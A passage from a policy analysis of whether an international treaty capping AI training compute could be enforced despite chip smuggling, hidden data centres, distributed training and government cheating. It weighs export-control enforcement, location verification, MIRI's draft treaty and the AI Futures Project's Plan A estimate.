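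Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Some treaty designers agree that detection has limits. Scher and colleagues describe only the very largest data centres, such as those above 100,000 H100e, as "hard to hide". Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres and recommend tracking the chips instead.

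The case against a cap is therefore strongest when the cap is low. A cluster able to break a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP could be far too small for satellites to find. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least about 40,000 H100e, a cluster large enough for satellites to detect if it is unconcealed, but one that might still be hidden successfully.

Waiting makes the search harder, because electrical power limits how much computing a hidden site can do, and chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site drawing 10 megawatts would hold about 40,000 H100e three years from now, enough to exceed even the highest cap within two years. A cap that kept new chips out of hidden sites would stop this growth only once it took effect.

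### Training across many sites

One objection is that nobody holds 660,000 smuggled H100e in one place, because brokers sell the chips to many different buyers. This dispersal makes the highest caps harder to break but does little to protect the lower ones. If the 4,800 chips in the largest single deal on CNAS's list were H100s, they would take more than 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but could reach 10²⁵ in two months.

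It also assumes that separate buyers can't combine their chips. Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results over fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, which requires much less communication. Rahman simulated such runs and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using groups of chips that are each too small to require registration under any proposal. That leaves a gap in enforcement unless governments track the chips themselves.

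The evidence for this is much stronger for low ceilings than for high ones. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's ceiling. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger. Rahman's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulation extrapolates to up to 250 times as many. Splitting a run also lowers the model's quality, because small sites can't hold a large model. In the simulation, a split run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model no better than one from a well-designed run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

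MIRI argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that governments would probably catch such a network, because it would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Any technician could report the network in return for a reward and legal protection, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence that led them to the rest. MIRI has since tightened its draft treaty so that owners must register groups of chips with a large amount of memory as well as those with high speed. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

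This reply is persuasive for very large runs, but a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites, so there would be far fewer people who could inform on it. MIRI also expects governments to locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the treaty begins, but it is doubtful that they could, because so many chips have no known owner. Rahman calls the existing technical countermeasures insufficient and would combine chip registers with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

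### Ageing chips

Another objection is that hidden chips will stop being a problem on their own as they wear out and fall behind new ones, provided their owners can't replace them. If Anyone Builds It, a website with notes on MIRI's draft treaty, gives the lifecycle of AI chips as "typically only a few years".

Chips seem to last longer than that when owners want to keep them. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023, but expects it to retire none in 2026 because demand for older chips is still strong. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones earn more for the same electricity. Someone trying to break a cap in secret would have less reason to replace them.

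Chips break down more slowly than "a few years" implies. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. Even if every failure had permanently destroyed a chip, half the chips would still be working after about four years at that rate. The rate might rise as chips age, and a hidden site would have more trouble getting spare parts.

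Better algorithms more than make up for these losses, so old chips would become more useful for breaking a cap even as they fell behind the newest ones. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given quality falls by a factor of three each year. After four years the requirement would be 81 times smaller, so a cluster that had lost half its chips could train a model that would once have needed about 40 times the original cluster's computing power. If a treaty slowed algorithmic progress to 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, the remaining chips could still do the work of two and a half of the original clusters.

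This kind of progress weakens a fixed cap even without smuggling. Daley points out that it could allow a legal run to produce the sort of model the threshold was meant to prevent. At the current pace, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in a little over four years, or in about eleven years at the slower pace. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and so look for ever smaller clusters.

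## The case that a treaty could hold where export controls leak

Grunewald and Fist, who are among those who have studied chip smuggling most closely, estimated in a CNAS paper that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. They argue that better enforcement can curtail the trade, and they attribute its size partly to the weakness of the agency responsible for stopping it. On this view, the smuggling record is much weaker evidence about a rule that both governments want to keep than about an underfunded rule that one government imposes on another.

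### Enforcement so far

BIS had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, although its workload had grown greatly since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the first chip controls in 2022. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' likely profits from three cases reported in the press were more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. In May 2024 the agency reportedly had two Mandarin speakers. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64 per cent.

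The law also gives sellers little reason to check their customers carefully. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a company that asks few questions runs little risk of prosecution. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. CNAS recommends rewarding whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial fraud. The SEC's programme has helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Grunewald and Fist expect extra enforcement to pay for itself, because several 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million.

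This evidence shows that Washington has put little effort into its export controls, but not that more effort would work. Even the existing effort has had some effect. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) judged that the controls on the whole "appear to be working", but warned that rented American capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's AI computing power.

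### Differences between export controls and a treaty

The main obstacle is that American enforcement stops at the Chinese border, and a bigger budget would not change that. Selling the chips is legal in China, and BIS can barely investigate there, so a smuggler only has to deceive officials until the servers arrive. If China joined a treaty, Chinese law would forbid the trade and inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. The owner would then have to keep the chips secret for as long as they ran, and any electrician, technician or parts supplier could become an informant.

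Physical access to hardware has helped expose smuggling before. According to CNAS, private researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia with the help of military hardware that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Nobody in China has both the opportunity and the motive to supply such evidence.

A cap would also remove some of the commercial demand for smuggled chips. Chinese companies want these chips largely to train models they can sell or publish, and a company that trained an illegally large model could not advertise it without drawing attention to its chips. But some companies might still want unregistered chips just to avoid inspections, and a military programme could still want them to train large models because it doesn't need customers.

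New chips would be easier to track under a treaty. Because so few companies can make them, inspectors could record each chip at the factory and trace it to a registered site. They could do this in Chinese factories too. Export controls don't cover Chinese-made chips, which by ChinaTalk's estimates provide twice as much computing power as smuggled ones. But counting chips at the factory is not foolproof. In 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, was under investigation over its role in making chips for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips.

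Under a treaty, Beijing would be responsible for finding and declaring the smuggled chips already in China. It can demand sales, tax and electricity records that Washington can't see. Since the trade is legal in China, most owners would have little to fear from coming forward, unless the treaty required them to give up their chips without compensation.

These advantages depend on the local government's cooperation, so a treaty between the United States and China would also have to include or put pressure on transit countries and other possible buyers. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

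### Location verification

Grunewald and Fist also want chip designers to add location verification, a feature that lets a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is. It works by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server can be at most

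d = c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the chip can't be on the Chinese mainland or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

Real replies take longer than this minimum, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays. Delay can only make a chip look further away than it is, so an owner can't cheat by relaying the server's message to a chip in China. A slow reply proves nothing, but a fast one proves that the chip is close, as long as its secret key is safe. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from a small device in Malaysia while the chip itself ran in China.

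The method shows where a chip is, but not what it is computing or for whom, so it would do nothing about rentals or an illegal training run at a registered site. It also can't locate a chip that is switched off, because the chip can't respond. CNAS would make regular proof of location a condition of importing chips, so an importer whose chips stopped responding would have to explain why.

The feature is software, so it could work on some chips already sold if they contain a suitable key, as the H100 does, and their owners install an update. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so for the existing stock, location verification would work mostly by elimination. Epoch AI could not name the owners of 3.4 million H100e. If companies proved where 3 million of those were, investigators would have 400,000 left to look for.

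BIS could require the feature now through its export licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make it compulsory for chips under export control. A congressional committee later recommended passing the bill, along with other measures against diversion. Even if Congress passes it, the act will cover only US exports and other chips subject to American rules, whereas a treaty could require the same proof for chips made in China.

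### Finding the chips already sold

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes furthest in dealing with existing chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

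A limit of 16 H100e is low enough to keep a single unregistered group under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100e perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, which by Rahman's formula is about the longest worthwhile run under a strict treaty. But the group would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Counting chips therefore can't enforce the approval rule for smaller runs, and the coalition would have to rely on informants and other evidence.

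To find the chips, the coalition would first require owners to report them. Police and intelligence agencies would check these reports against supply-chain records, electricity use and public information. Police would also follow up online advertisements for unregistered chips. The draft also provides for whistleblowers and for challenge inspections, which are visits to places where a member suspects undeclared chips. Owners would move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some inspections.

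Several imperfect methods can together give a good chance of detection. Suppose four methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, rising to 94 per cent after two years. The chance is much lower if one person can defeat several methods at once, for example by controlling both the electricity records and the employees.

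The search also becomes harder as the limit shrinks. If a million H100e were missing and the limit were 100,000, inspectors would be looking for at most ten illegal sites. With a limit of 16, the same chips could be spread across tens of thousands of sites, many of them ordinary server rooms. The low limit would still hinder a large training run, because an organiser would have to connect many of those sites.

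MIRI considers its scheme technically sufficient "if implemented today" but accepts that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. It expects the United States and China to attract most other countries with security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and to sanction those that refuse. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project.

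### The Plan A estimate

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026, comes with an estimate of how much a government could hide from such a system. In the scenario, which they call Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Larsen and his colleagues recommend this plan but don't expect governments to follow it.

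The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of Plan A's policies are competent. China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Readers of the scenario reported a median of 1.5 million H100e, and the project replied that this figure does not yet account for detection. The secret Chinese project in one version of the story has about 500,000 H100e.

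The percentages look small because the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. The interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, which includes Epoch AI's whole range for smuggling through 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million). So the AI Futures Project does not assume that a treaty would stop diversion on today's scale. It is optimistic because it expects a secret project could do little with the chips.

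About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research and development, 200 times as much as the secret project has. New algorithms would spread to the secret project, especially since all research would be public, but chips would not. Plan A therefore lets lawful developers advance mainly by adding chips and tries to slow progress in algorithms. One reader calculated that the secret project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, compared with 2031 in an unrestrained race. In the scenario, the other countries are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists.

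The weakest assumption in this argument is that a secret project needs roughly the same methods as everyone else. A reader objected that 1.5 million H100e perform at least 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, while a human brain may need only about 10¹⁵. If the secret project discovered how to learn as efficiently as a brain, it would have enough hardware for more than a million brains. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that such leaps have rarely been made with far less computing power than usual. That makes one unlikely in any given year, but the secret project would have more than ten years to search, with help from AI models.

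In *Plan A*, a post written the day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that his colleagues had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He also suggests that a version of the plan based mainly on limiting computing power would be easier to enforce.

### Small hidden stocks under a low cap

A fixed cap might be easier to enforce, but it would lose the protection that Plan A gets from outgrowing its rivals. Lawful developers would stop at the ceiling, so a secret project would no longer have to keep up with their growth. The 500,000 H100e in the scenario could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ceiling in the main proposals, in 58 days.

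Kokotajlo concedes that 100,000 hidden chips might matter in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, though he thinks they would give a country little advantage under Plan A. Over ten years, a secret project could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and come within a few years of automating AI research.

Defenders of dismantling answer that the same world would have few advanced robots or automated factories. A country that wanted to turn its secret AI into military power would have to build them, and other countries would notice and could attack. This reply is fair for conventional military power but less convincing for an AI that could do serious damage through computer networks alone.

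### When the cheat is a government

Smugglers have to hide from at least some governments, whereas a government that breaks a treaty can use its own police, power companies and intelligence services to help it cheat. It could put a data centre inside a steelworks, where high electricity use already has an innocent explanation. It could also threaten potential whistleblowers, and so defeat several of MIRI's detection methods at once.

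Some smugglers may already have ties to states. According to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the head of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing chips, is an alleged Chinese spy. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy. The allegation is unproven, and even if true, it would not show that Beijing directed any diversion.

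A government may also have a motive to cheat, because a model slightly more powerful than the treaty allows could give it an advantage, however dangerous both sides believe AI to be. If they are more afraid, they will agree on a lower cap, but the advantage of exceeding it remains. But leaders frightened enough to sign such a treaty might be just as frightened of their own secret project, and they would have to consider what happens if they are caught. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down.

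Negotiations would give a dishonest government time to prepare. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how this happened with high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. The American plan to restrict it leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

Treaty talks would probably last longer and be harder to keep secret. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, half the chips in existence when a treaty begins are less than a year old, and three-quarters are less than two years old. A hoarder with two years' warning could therefore draw on a further quarter of the world's stock, which the Plan A estimate leaves out because it assumes a one-year head start. The hoarder would also have more time to build hidden sites and falsify records. Governments could limit the damage by recording chip sales before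 talks begin, for example through the notices of export and resale that CNAS proposed in 2025.

Assuming competent American enforcement is also generous. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it. The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent therefore reflects what good enforcement might achieve, and America's record so far is worse. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had moved about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, without needing to hide it from the Chinese authorities. A similar share of the stock in the 2029 scenario would be about 6 million H100e.
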